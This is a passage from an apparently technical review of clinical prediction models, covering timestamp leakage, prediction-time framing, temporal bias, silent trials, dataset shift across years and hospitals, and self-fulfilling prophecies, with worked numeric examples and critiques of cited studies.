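| 2020–21, warehouse | 26,864 | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live feed | 26,864 | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The extra extraction makes it possible to split the loss of AUROC into two parts:

0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767)

0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016.

The −0.005 is the effect of the new year, which brought different patients and a pandemic, and the 0.016 is the effect of the data feed. By this calculation, the model did slightly better in the new year, and the data feed caused the whole loss.

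The evidence for this split is weak. Only 188 patients in the live year had the infection, and the 95% confidence interval for the total loss runs from −0.033 to 0.056. Ötles and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of the feed was not statistically significant, although they name it as the main cause in their abstract. They also calculated the uncertainty by resampling each dataset independently, but the two datasets from 2020–21 contain the same patients, so resampling them in pairs would probably have given a more precise estimate.

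Nearly all of the change in the Brier score came from the new year. The researchers call the model's calibration fair, but fewer than 1% of stays involved the infection, and predicting 0.7% for every stay would give a Brier score of about 0.007. The model's scores can rank patients but are not reliable as probabilities.

To find out where the 0.016 came from, the researchers replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the warehouse values, using the first half-year of data. Replacing the data on drugs from earlier hospital visits raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787. Replacing the data on current drugs added 0.005, replacing ward locations added 0.003, and no other group added more than 0.001.

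Drugs from earlier visits are part of the patient's history, so the live feed probably lacked information that already existed. This is a fault the hospital can repair rather than leakage of later data from the warehouse. The live feed also failed on 10 of the 356 days, and these failures affected the stays of most patients whose scores differed greatly between the two sources. Leakage may therefore account for only a small part of the 0.016.

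### Several times for one entry

Ötles and colleagues found that some of the warehouse's data was added or changed later. The flag marking a laboratory result as abnormal could appear up to a day after the result, and doctors changed the start and end dates of drugs as their plans changed. An entry can therefore have several times for later changes, in addition to the time of the event and the time when staff could first read the entry. A developer's filter has to account for these later changes too.

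Suppose a model scores an invented man at 06:00 on Thursday, his fourth day in hospital. At 10:40 the laboratory reports that he has *C. difficile*. At 11:00 his doctor stops the antibiotic that probably allowed the bacterium to grow. The record contains four relevant entries:

- A nurse measured his pulse at 05:30 but entered it at 07:10.
- Another nurse drew blood at 05:10, and the laboratory reported his white blood cell count at 06:25.
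- The laboratory reported his creatinine on Wednesday evening, but the "high" flag appeared at 09:00 on Thursday.
- His doctor ordered the antibiotic on Tuesday for a week. After the change at 11:00, the database shows it as ending on Thursday.

The model starts from log odds of −5 and adds a weight for each "yes" below.

| Input | Weight | Filter on event time | Filter on first entry | What staff could see at 06:00 |
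|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse above 100 | 0.4 | yes | no | no |
| High white cell count | 0.8 | yes | no | no |
| Creatinine flagged high | 0.3 | yes | yes | no |
| Antibiotic ends today | 1.0 | yes | yes | no |
| Predicted risk | | 7.6% | 2.4% | 0.7% |

If the hospital's alert threshold is 5%, a test that filters on event time will show a warning more than four hours before the laboratory's report, but in live use the model would give no warning. The antibiotic's end date is the most misleading input because the doctor changed it in response to the infection. Filtering on the time of first entry doesn't help, because the order dates from Tuesday.

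Dropping every entry changed after 06:00 would create a new leak. The man's antibiotic order would disappear from the inputs, and such orders would disappear more often for patients who turned out to be infected. Deleting pneumonia codes from the 2008 contest data revealed which patients had pneumonia in a similar way.

The full solution is to reconstruct what the database contained at 06:00, which is possible only if the hospital keeps old versions of its entries. Ötles and colleagues recommend building such a history. In the meantime, they replaced drug orders with records of the drugs nurses had given. These records appear later than orders, so the model has less early information, but they change less often, so its inputs look the same in training and in use.

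If a database has no filing times, a developer can assume a delay. *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values* describes models that estimate intensive-care patients' blood results hour by hour. The developers withheld all blood gas and metabolic results from the hour of the prediction and the hour before. This delay would have been long enough for the lactate in the earlier sepsis example, which took 48 minutes, but not for the blood culture, which took two days. A fixed delay also does not account for later corrections.

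### Counting back from an outcome nobody knows yet

Even with correct timestamps, the developer must still choose when the model makes its predictions. It can run once (for example, 12 hours after admission), repeatedly throughout the stay, or whenever staff do something specific, such as ordering a test. A hospital can use any of these schedules because it can tell when each moment has arrived.

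Researchers with finished records can also count back from the outcome and train the model on data from, say, 12 hours before sepsis began, but nobody on a ward can tell when a patient is 12 hours from sepsis.

Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, used MIMIC-III to test how much this matters. For one task, predicting death in hospital, a model they trained and tested on data from 24 hours before death or discharge had an AUROC of 0.963. But this test mostly compares people who are about to die with people who are about to go home, and the two groups are easy to tell apart.

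In a more realistic test, with repeated predictions from admission onwards, a model trained on predictions timed the same way scored 0.882, while one trained by counting back in daily steps scored 0.831. The 0.963 isn't directly comparable with either score because it comes from a single prediction per patient, made when prediction is easiest.

The realistic approach also requires careful selection of training data. A model trained only on data from 12 hours after admission had an AUROC of 0.821 when the researchers used it throughout the stay. Patients with long stays supply more training rows than others. When the researchers instead drew six rows at random from each stay, the AUROC rose from 0.882 to 0.900.

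Their other task was to predict whether a patient's blood potassium would be low within 12 hours.

| Prediction times in training | Prediction times in testing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours before each potassium test | 12 hours before each potassium test | 0.897 |
| 12 hours before each potassium test | Every 12 hours from admission | 0.740 |
| Every 12 hours from admission | Every 12 hours from admission | 0.829 |
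| At each potassium test order | At each potassium test order | 0.738 |

Counting back made the model look much better than it was in realistic use, and training from admission produced a better model, but the size of these differences is uncertain. Sherman and colleagues used the most recent earlier potassium result as the label when there was none at the time they wanted to predict. The set of predictions from admission has 2.8 million rows, but the patients had only about 650,000 potassium tests, so most labels must reuse a result. In some rows, the result the model had to predict was probably already among its inputs. A model trained on such rows can learn to copy the last result, which may partly explain why training from admission did better than counting back.

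The 0.897 is also strange. The top and bottom rows of the table cover nearly the same tests, but the predictions made 12 hours earlier were far more accurate than those made at the time of the order. One would expect the opposite, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The warning against counting back is sound, but 0.897 is a doubtful measure of how much counting back inflates results.

### One set of sepsis records, four prediction schedules

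Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021), in *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, ran a similar comparison on 19,976 admissions to Danish hospital wards, 6.25% of which involved sepsis. They trained five kinds of model, including extra trees (which averages many partly random decision trees), on each of four prediction schedules.

| Prediction times | Best AUROC of the five | Extra trees | Logistic regression | Rows with sepsis to rows without |
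|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours before onset, or a time based on a random point for patients without sepsis | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.752 | 1 to 15 |
| Every 6 hours | 0.756 | 0.566 | 0.703 | 1 to 750 |
| Every 6 hours after the first sign of organ dysfunction | 0.747 | 0.593 | 0.684 | 1 to 483 |
| Whenever staff calculated an early warning score | 0.779 | 0.719 | 0.735 | 1 to 244 |

Extra trees performed best of the five algorithms when the researchers counted back from onset and worst on every other schedule. A developer who chose an algorithm that way would have picked the one least suited to the ward. The model trained by counting back also learned that high blood oxygen is a sign of sepsis. Lauritsen and colleagues call this plainly wrong and suspect that the choice of prediction times caused it, but they do not show how.

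The prediction task also differs between the schedules. With counting back, the model has to recognize patients exactly 12 hours before onset, while with the other three it predicts whether sepsis will begin at any time in the next 12 hours. This may explain some of the difference in AUROC. The researchers used future information to select patients for all four schedules, because they excluded stays shorter than 24 hours or longer than 50 days. They acknowledge that a hospital could not apply these exclusions to live data.

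Staff decide when to calculate the early warning score. When the model made predictions at those times, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.192, against about 0.004 for random guessing. With predictions every six hours, it was 0.007, against about 0.001. Staff record a nearly complete set of vital signs for each early warning score, whereas over a third of the rows on the six-hour schedule had no heart rate. Staff probably also assess patients more often when they are worried about them. Running the model when staff calculate the score is legitimate and should reduce false alarms, but it can't help a patient whom nobody has thought to assess.

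### Predicting births from January's records

A case-control study compares people who had an outcome with people who did not. In *Temporal bias in case-control design*, Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021) use "temporal bias" to mean the error that arises when such a study observes the cases at a time defined by their outcome. They chose childbirth as an extreme example because doctors know exactly how a pregnancy develops.

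The study used insurance records of 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December 2015 and 30,000 women of similar age and address who did not give birth that year. One set of models was trained on one month of records from three months before the birth, or before a matched date for the other women. Most of the mothers would have been about six months pregnant by then, so their records contained plenty of evidence of the pregnancy.

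These models did very well on other records selected in the same way. They performed far worse when the researchers used them to predict, from everyone's January records, who would give birth that year. Most of the errors were missed births. Women who gave birth between October and December had few or no signs of pregnancy in January, and the models rated many of them as very unlikely to have a baby. Models trained on January records performed better on this task because they had learned from records with the same limited information.

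A neural network beat logistic regression on the artificial test but did worse on the realistic one. As with extra trees in the Danish data, the more flexible method was better at learning a pattern that the study's design had created.

The same bias can exaggerate a single risk factor's association with disease. Yuan and colleagues reconsidered a study that measured lipoprotein(a), a blood protein linked to heart disease, when patients arrived with a heart attack. They simulated what the study would have found if it had measured the protein at random earlier times. If the protein had risen gradually before the attack, the association would have been 17% to 64% as strong as reported. These percentages depend on assumed patterns of increase because the study had no earlier measurements from these patients.

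They recommend starting everyone's observation on a date that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as a birthday or the first of January. If researchers must count back from the outcome, they can vary the interval at random, as long as it covers the whole development of the disease. The exclusion gaps in the pancreatic cancer studies are also measured back from diagnosis, so researchers can use them to test a model on old records, but a hospital can't apply them to a patient.

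### When patients have windows of different lengths

The length of the record that a developer includes can also reveal the outcome. In the sepsis design that Lasko and colleagues criticize, records stop at either onset or discharge, so the time since admission is a clue. Suppose three patients develop sepsis after 5, 9 and 30 hours, and four others go home without it after 20, 60, 90 and 120 hours. A model that gives shorter records a higher risk correctly ranks 11 of the 12 possible pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, an AUROC of 0.92. If the hospital instead scores all seven patients four hours after admission, their records are the same length and the model's AUROC is 0.5.

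A model's inputs can include information that isn't available at the intended prediction time. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* rated 12 of 13 reports at high risk of bias because of their inputs. The models were nominally intended for use around the time of admission or catheter insertion, but seven of the final models included the total time that the catheter stayed in. In one report, this was 21 days for infected patients and 7 days for the others, a difference that doesn't exist at insertion, when every patient has had the catheter for zero days.

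The reviewers interpret the longer times as evidence that catheter days accumulated after the infection. The difference alone can't show this, because leaving a catheter in for longer also raises the risk of infection. Even if every extra day came before the infection, the total would be unknown at insertion. A model that runs daily could properly use the number of days so far.

### Information that is early enough but no use

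A correct cutoff removes only future data, so *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* recommends that developers also consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of predictions. It treats leakage as a matter of tradeoffs and illustrates appropriate and inappropriate cases with real clinical models.

The antibiotic order for the hypothetical woman with sepsis shows why cadence, or how often a model makes predictions, matters. A model that runs once at triage cannot receive the order. A model that runs every 20 minutes will receive it soon after 10:44, and its score will rise after the physician has already acted.

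Perspective depends on who reads that later score, as with the lactate order. A nurse who reviews every likely sepsis case in the hospital might want it even though the physician doesn't. As for applicability, the hospital could stop scoring the patient at the first order, and developers could exclude later scores from their tests, as in the evaluations of Epic's model that used only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis.

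*Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025), a guide for developers, gives the example of predicting death when staff disconnect a ventilator because the family has decided to end treatment. Every input comes before the death, but staff already know the outcome. The guide suggests changing the label to count contact with palliative care, transfer to palliative care or death as the outcome. The model would then have to make its prediction before the decision to end treatment. However, the new label depends partly on when doctors call the palliative care team, which may differ between hospitals for equally ill patients.

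Another option is to leave treatments out of the inputs. *Machine learning prediction of sepsis in paralytic ileus using interpretable clinical models*, a study of patients whose bowels had stopped moving, used only data from the first 12 hours and excluded all treatments from the main model. A separate analysis added antibiotics, ventilation and other treatments to measure how much they improved prediction. The comparison is useful, but the paper's description of the main model's assessment as "treatment-unbiased" goes too far, because fluids given in the second hour can raise the blood pressure that the model uses from the tenth.

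### What software, checklists and silent trials can detect

Articles often describe prediction times too vaguely for anyone to reproduce them. *ACES* (2024) presents a program that lets researchers write a shareable definition of their patients and prediction task, then extract the matching data from any dataset stored as a stream of events. MEDS, the Medical Event Data Standard, is a common format for such data. Another team can run the same definition on its own hospital's records, and a reader can check whether the prediction time depends on the outcome.

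Such software can only use the times in the data it receives. If whoever converted the records gave the invented man's white cell count the time of the blood draw rather than the time of the result, a 06:00 cutoff would still include it. A task definition also couldn't restore the antibiotic's original end date.

Checklists apply to a model's published description. TRIPOD+AI lists what a report of a prediction model should contain, and PROBAST+AI helps reviewers judge the model's risk of bias. In 2021, Lauritsen and colleagues asked for TRIPOD, the earlier version of TRIPOD+AI, to require details of the prediction window, the time between predictions, and the event that triggers each prediction. These details let a reader spot a model whose prediction times were set by counting back from onset. The catheter review shows that reviewers can also use the articles alone to find inputs that would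 not be available at the prediction time.

*Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, a review of studies of children in intensive care, considers it a mark of quality when researchers declare, defend and enforce their prediction time. Readers can find the declaration and defence in an article, but they need the code and data to check the enforcement. For example, a team may sincerely report that it used "data from the first 12 hours" when it filtered on the time of the blood draw, which can include results that came back later. The same review advises researchers whose labels depend on local practice to repeat the analysis with other label definitions, such as one without antibiotics. This can reveal a dependence on doctors' orders that checking timestamps would not.

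Automated audits so far cover narrower faults. *Label leakage unmasked* proposes a five-stage audit called CLEAR-RD for labels that a rule computes from the inputs. Its example is autism screening, where the label comes from the answers to a ten-item questionnaire, so a model given those answers needs only to relearn the scoring rule. When the researchers removed the answers and kept demographic data, the AUROCs of three very different model families were within 0.04 of one another, which suggests that the choice of model mattered little.

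The same approach could be useful for Sepsis-3 labels, which also come from a rule applied to data that may be among the inputs. But CLEAR-RD checks for overlap between inputs and label, not for entries with the wrong time, so it would not catch a late white cell count.

A silent trial, like the year of hidden scores at Michigan, is the most direct test of timing because future data do not yet exist when the model makes its prediction. That trial exposed missing drug histories, late flags and days when the feed failed. Such tests were still unusual in 2022, when Sun, Depraetere and colleagues wrote in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* that developers had evaluated very few models in a clinical workflow. They evaluated models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury in live use at three hospitals.

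Silent trials are slow when the outcome is rare. A full year at Michigan produced too few infections to establish whether a loss of 0.016 was real. A hospital can check the inputs much sooner by saving the live values and comparing them with the warehouse values a month or so later, since most corrections at Michigan happened within 30 days of discharge. Ötles and colleagues found that 77% of the model's 8,070 inputs differed at least once, and 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. This comparison doesn't depend on any infections occurring, but the model's weights are needed to tell which differences matter.

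Neither the comparison nor the silent trial would reveal a problem with an antibiotic order that reaches the model on time, because the order looks the same in both feeds. Detecting that problem still requires comparing alert times with order times, as in the studies of Epic's model.

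## What happens to these models when practice changes

A silent trial tests a model under a hospital's current practice, so it can't show what will happen when staff change which tests they order or how they record them. MIMIC covers enough years to study such changes, but its curators shift every patient's dates, so most researchers mix patients from all years in both training and testing. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues obtained the real years under a special agreement, trained models on earlier patients and tested them on later ones.

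### New codes for old measurements

The study used 21,877 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, which covers 2001 to 2012. The models took data from the first 24 hours of each stay and predicted whether the patient would die in intensive care (7.4% did) and whether the stay would last more than three days (47.1% did). The inputs were seven demographic features and 181 vital signs and laboratory tests, with indicators of when staff had taken each measurement.

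In 2008 the hospital replaced its record software. Nurses still measured heart rate, but the database now stored it under item code 220045 instead of 211. For a model trained on code 211, the column for that code was empty for every new patient, and the training data contained nothing under the new code.

Nestor and colleagues compared models that used the raw item codes with models that used 68 expert-defined groups, each combining the codes for the same quantity. For each test year from 2003 onwards, they retrained both versions on all earlier years. The table gives the results for predicting death. "Largest drop" is the AUROC in 2003 minus the AUROC in the worst later year. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a neural network that, like a GRU, reads a sequence step by step.

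| Model | Average AUROC, raw codes | Average AUROC, grouped codes | Largest drop, raw codes | Largest drop, grouped codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

For length of stay, the random forest's largest drop in AUROC was 0.10 with raw codes and 0.03 with grouped ones. AUROCs for this outcome had less room to fall because they averaged only 0.60 to 0.69.

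Renamed columns caused most of the 0.29 drop, rather than changes in how clinicians treated patients. Grouping the codes removed about four fifths of the drop without altering what staff did. The remaining 0.06 may reflect changes in practice or in patients, but some of it is probably chance. The dataset averages about 135 deaths a year, so an AUROC near 0.85 has a margin of error of roughly 0.04 in any one year. Choosing the worst of nine later years also exaggerates the decline.

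Ignoring dates hid much of the problem with raw codes. The random forest had an AUROC of 0.82 when the researchers ignored dates and an average of 0.76 when they tested it year by year. With grouped codes, the figures were 0.86 and 0.85, so ignoring dates made little difference.

### When a test becomes routine

Grouping codes doesn't help if a code stays the same but its meaning changes. In the earlier lactate example, the order was the model's only input, and the model lost all ability to rank patients when the hospital began testing everyone. Most models have other inputs. Suppose a model also uses blood pressure, and doctors at first order lactate only for patients they suspect are getting worse. The numbers below are invented.

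| Patients | Number | Number who deteriorate | Predicted risk when doctors test on suspicion | Predicted risk when they test everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not suspected, normal blood pressure | 700 | 7 | 1% | 10% |
| Not suspected, low blood pressure | 100 | 3 | 3% | 30% |
| Suspected, normal blood pressure | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| Suspected, low blood pressure | 100 | 30 | 30% | 30% |

At first the model is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.85. Once every patient has a lactate order, it predicts that 140 patients will deteriorate, but only 50 do, and its AUROC falls to 0.74.

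As in the earlier example, recalibration can correct the predicted risks, here to 2.1% for normal blood pressure and 16.5% for low, but it can't correct how the model ranks patients. Recovering the lost AUROC would require another record of the doctors' suspicion or a measurement that provides the same predictive information.

Models can also become less well calibrated while largely keeping their ability to rank patients, as they did over nine years in a study of hospital-acquired kidney injury that Nestor and colleagues cite. Their own study reports only AUROC, so it doesn't show whether the models with grouped codes still gave correct probabilities.

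Real changes in ordering are harder to interpret. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that predicts death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. One hospital began ordering fewer tests for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and for D-dimer, which doctors use to look for blood clots. After these changes, the model's AUROC was 0.12 lower for patients with respiratory disease. It fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system after the BNP change, and by 0.16 for those with digestive diseases after the D-dimer change.

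These losses are consistent with the lactate example, but the missing tests may not have caused them. It isn't obvious why fewer BNP tests should matter so much for neurological patients. The article highlights the groups with large falls, and its margins describe variation between five training runs, not between samples of patients. It is also inconsistent about which change came in 2015 and which came about three years later.

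A change in practice that looks dangerous may have little effect. Subasri and colleagues detected no shift when two of the hospitals they studied adopted a more sensitive troponin test in 2015.

### Sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off alerts from the Epic sepsis model after nurses reported that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They used a score threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

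Three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) triggered an alert each day. Three weeks after, 1,363 of 6,634 did (21%). The number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%.

Part of the rise in the percentage comes from the drop in patient numbers after hospitals cancelled planned operations. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts would have come from 14% of those who remained. The drop doesn't explain the 410 extra alerts a day, many of which probably came from patients who were very ill with COVID-19. Wong, Cao and colleagues note that over a quarter of patients hospitalized in the first wave died or had to be moved to intensive care.

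In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to a medical journal, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the Michigan alerts "spurious" and write that the pandemic had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of them chaired the committee that turned off the model. The change they describe is plausible, since a fever in April 2020 was much more likely than before to mean a viral infection.

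But Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because COVID-19 can cause sepsis. The researchers make the more practical objection that hospitals had designed their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert might prompt the wrong care. The count is good evidence that the alerts became a heavier burden on already busy staff, but not that the model's predictions became less accurate.

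Not every model performed worse during the pandemic. Michigan's *C. difficile* model ranked patients about as well in the first pandemic year as in the year before. In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues found a shift in April 2020 but none when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data.

### Two children's hospitals that code differently

Moving a model to another hospital can change what its inputs mean. The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto and Lucile Packard Children's Hospital in California have patients of similar ages, with fairly similar laboratory results. Yet across about 84,000 admissions between 2018 and 2022, the odds of a diagnosis code for high blood potassium were 18.4 times as high in California (99.9% confidence interval 10.1 to 33.4). The odds of a code for a low count of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, were 2.2 times as high there.

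A model trained in California to predict the potassium code would predict far more cases in Toronto than the hospital's records contain, even if the children were equally ill. Its calibration would look very poor, but most of the apparent error would come from the label. If the code were an input instead, its absence would be weaker evidence of normal potassium in Toronto than in California.

Laboratory results avoid only part of this difficulty. The Toronto hospital ordered fewer tests per day, and the two hospitals used different normal ranges for potassium and platelets. A model that receives "high" or "normal" instead of the number could therefore get different inputs for two children with the same result. The comparison did not include a prediction model, so it doesn't show how much these differences would reduce accuracy. Differences in how the hospitals' databases store diagnoses may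 also explain part of the gap in coding.

Lasko and colleagues treat a new hospital and a later year at the same hospital as versions of one problem, and point out that it is as old as the field. In 1961, Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model that linked symptoms to disease, for congenital heart defects, and it later failed on data from elsewhere. They propose splitting a model into two parts:

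process model: P(C, E | O, T, S)

disease model: P(Z, Y | C, E).

The process model takes three inputs: the contents of the record (O), the hospital and period (T), and the decisions about what to measure and when (S). It uses them to estimate the causes (C) and effects (E) of the patient's disease, neither of which is observed directly. The disease model uses these estimates to predict the disease (Z) and the label (Y).

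Suppose clinicians at one hospital order a lactate test only when they suspect poor circulation, while those at another order it for every patient. The first hospital's process model would count the order as a sign of poor circulation, and the second's would give it no weight. Each would output an estimate of the patient's circulation, which the same disease model could use at either hospital. If the first hospital changed its policy, developers would have to retrain only its process model.

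The best evidence for the idea comes from eye scans. According to Lasko and colleagues, a model that decided which patients to refer to a specialist was wrong in 5.5% of cases on its original type of scanner and in 46% on another. The model had one part that outlined the layers of tissue and another that made the decision from the outlines. After its developers retrained only the first part, the error rate on the new scanner fell to 3%.

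This worked because people can mark the layers of a retina on a scan. No one can mark a patient's true state of health for every hour of a hospital record, and Lasko and colleagues knew of no full implementation of their proposal. They also raise the objection that a hospital that must retrain part of the model might as well retrain all of it. They concede that this can be practical and effective, but argue that a separate disease model would give hospitals medical knowledge they could share. That is a good reason to do the research, but a hospital that needs a working model now will probably do better to retrain the one it has.

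### Models that change the outcomes they predict

If a hospital acts on a model's predictions, the model itself changes practice. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the more a model and the care it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to get worse.

Suppose a model divides 1,000 ward patients into 100 at high risk, of whom 40 would die, and 900 at low risk, of whom 45 would die. The hospital gives the high-risk patients extra care, and only 10 of them die. The care prompted by the model saves 30 lives, but the model's AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.54 because the patients it flagged now die at a rate closer to everyone else's.

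A prediction model can also change practice in a way that harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts shorter survival for them and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients who needed it.

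In an invented example, 500 patients have fast-growing tumours and 500 have slow-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 40% of the fast-growing group and 60% of the slow-growing group survive six months. Without radiotherapy, survival falls to 20% in the fast-growing group and stays at 60% in the other. The new policy causes 100 more deaths and also raises the AUROC.

| Use of the model | Deaths before | Deaths after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
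|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra care for 100 high-risk ward patients | 85 | 55 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| No radiotherapy for 500 patients with fast-growing tumours | 500 | 600 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

A hospital that monitored only AUROC would withdraw the model that saved lives and keep the one that cost them.

Calibration is more informative here. On the ward, the model predicted that 40% of the high-risk patients would die, and 10% did. In the cancer clinic, it predicted that 60% of patients with fast-growing tumours would die within six months, and 80% did. The direction of the error distinguishes the two cases, as long as nothing else has changed the death rate. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, each group's outcomes must have stayed the same, because the same prediction for that group was correct both times.

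The proof and the radiotherapy example assume that the hospital treated either everyone or no one before the model arrived, that patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, and that doctors always follow the model. In simulations under these simple assumptions, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUROC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. The paper therefore shows that a model can be both accurate and harmful, but not how often this happens in hospitals, where doctors can overrule a score. The danger is still plausible. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point to the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use specifically to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

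### Retraining, monitoring and leaving inputs out

Refitting the model is the usual response to a decline, but in these two examples it could make matters worse. On the ward, a refitted model would put the high-risk patients' risk at 10%. If the hospital reserved extra care for patients above 20%, they would lose it, and deaths among them would return to 40. In the cancer clinic, refitting would make the predictions match the new death rate, which would remove the only sign of the 100 extra deaths. Lenert and colleagues warn that refitting may not be the best response and recommend building the intervention into the model.

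For the radiotherapy decision, this would mean predicting survival with and without treatment. As in the pneumonia project, the hospital's own records aren't enough to predict survival without treatment, so that prediction would need a trial or data from comparable untreated patients elsewhere.

When the change comes from outside the model, retraining is more promising but can be slow. Nestor and colleagues' models lost accuracy in 2008 despite yearly retraining, because nearly all the training data still used the old codes. Of the models with raw codes, only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of new data. Subasri and colleagues got their best results when, each time a monitoring system detected a shift, they updated the model with patient data from the previous 60 days. Longer training made the model fit the recent patients too closely and lose what it had learned before.

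They report that this raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with an unchanged model. The figure is very hard to believe. The unchanged model's AUROC would have had to fall to 0.56 or below, even if the updated model were perfect, but in the patient groups the article reports, the AUROC on 2019 and 2020 data was between 0.75 and 0.87. The figure may be a misprint, and until someone explains it, the study is weak evidence for the size of the benefit.

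Their monitoring method works without waiting for outcomes. It compares the distribution of the model's recent scores with the distribution in older data and raises an alarm if they differ. It would detect routine lactate testing almost at once, since most patients' scores would jump. But it would miss the harm in the cancer clinic, where the tumours and scores stay the same and only the deaths change. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* warns against taking similar distributions as proof that nothing has shifted. It also conjectures that different kinds of shift usually occur together, which would make it hard to trace an alarm to a single cause.

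Hospitals plan some changes themselves, so they don't need a statistical alarm to detect them. Finlayson and colleagues list new order sets, which are standard bundles of tests and treatments, among the changes that can heavily affect a model, and recommend that hospital leaders report them to the committee responsible for the models. Before making lactate tests routine, a hospital could take last month's patients, mark every one as having a lactate order, and rerun the model. This would show how far the scores would rise, but not how well they would rank new patients.

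Developers can also leave out inputs that depend on local habits. In the lactate example, a model that used only blood pressure would have an AUROC of 0.74 both before and after the change, and would stay calibrated. But it would never have the extra accuracy that the other model starts with and later loses. Whether leaving out these inputs is worthwhile depends on how long the hospital's ordering habits last. Lasko and colleagues doubt that this approach would work in general, because local practice affects nearly everything in a record, and removing all of it could ruin the model.

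Training on larger and more varied data might make a model less dependent on one hospital's habits. Delphi-2M lost only a little accuracy in the Danish registries, which is encouraging. The published test of Epic's much larger Comet used only health systems that had supplied its training data, so it did not measure accuracy elsewhere. In Toronto, training on all seven hospitals instead of one type of hospital raised the AUROC by about 0.04. But more data from other places helps only if those places resemble the hospital that will use the model. When Subasri and colleagues fine-tuned models on increasing amounts of data from community hospitals, performance at the academic hospitals got steadily worse.
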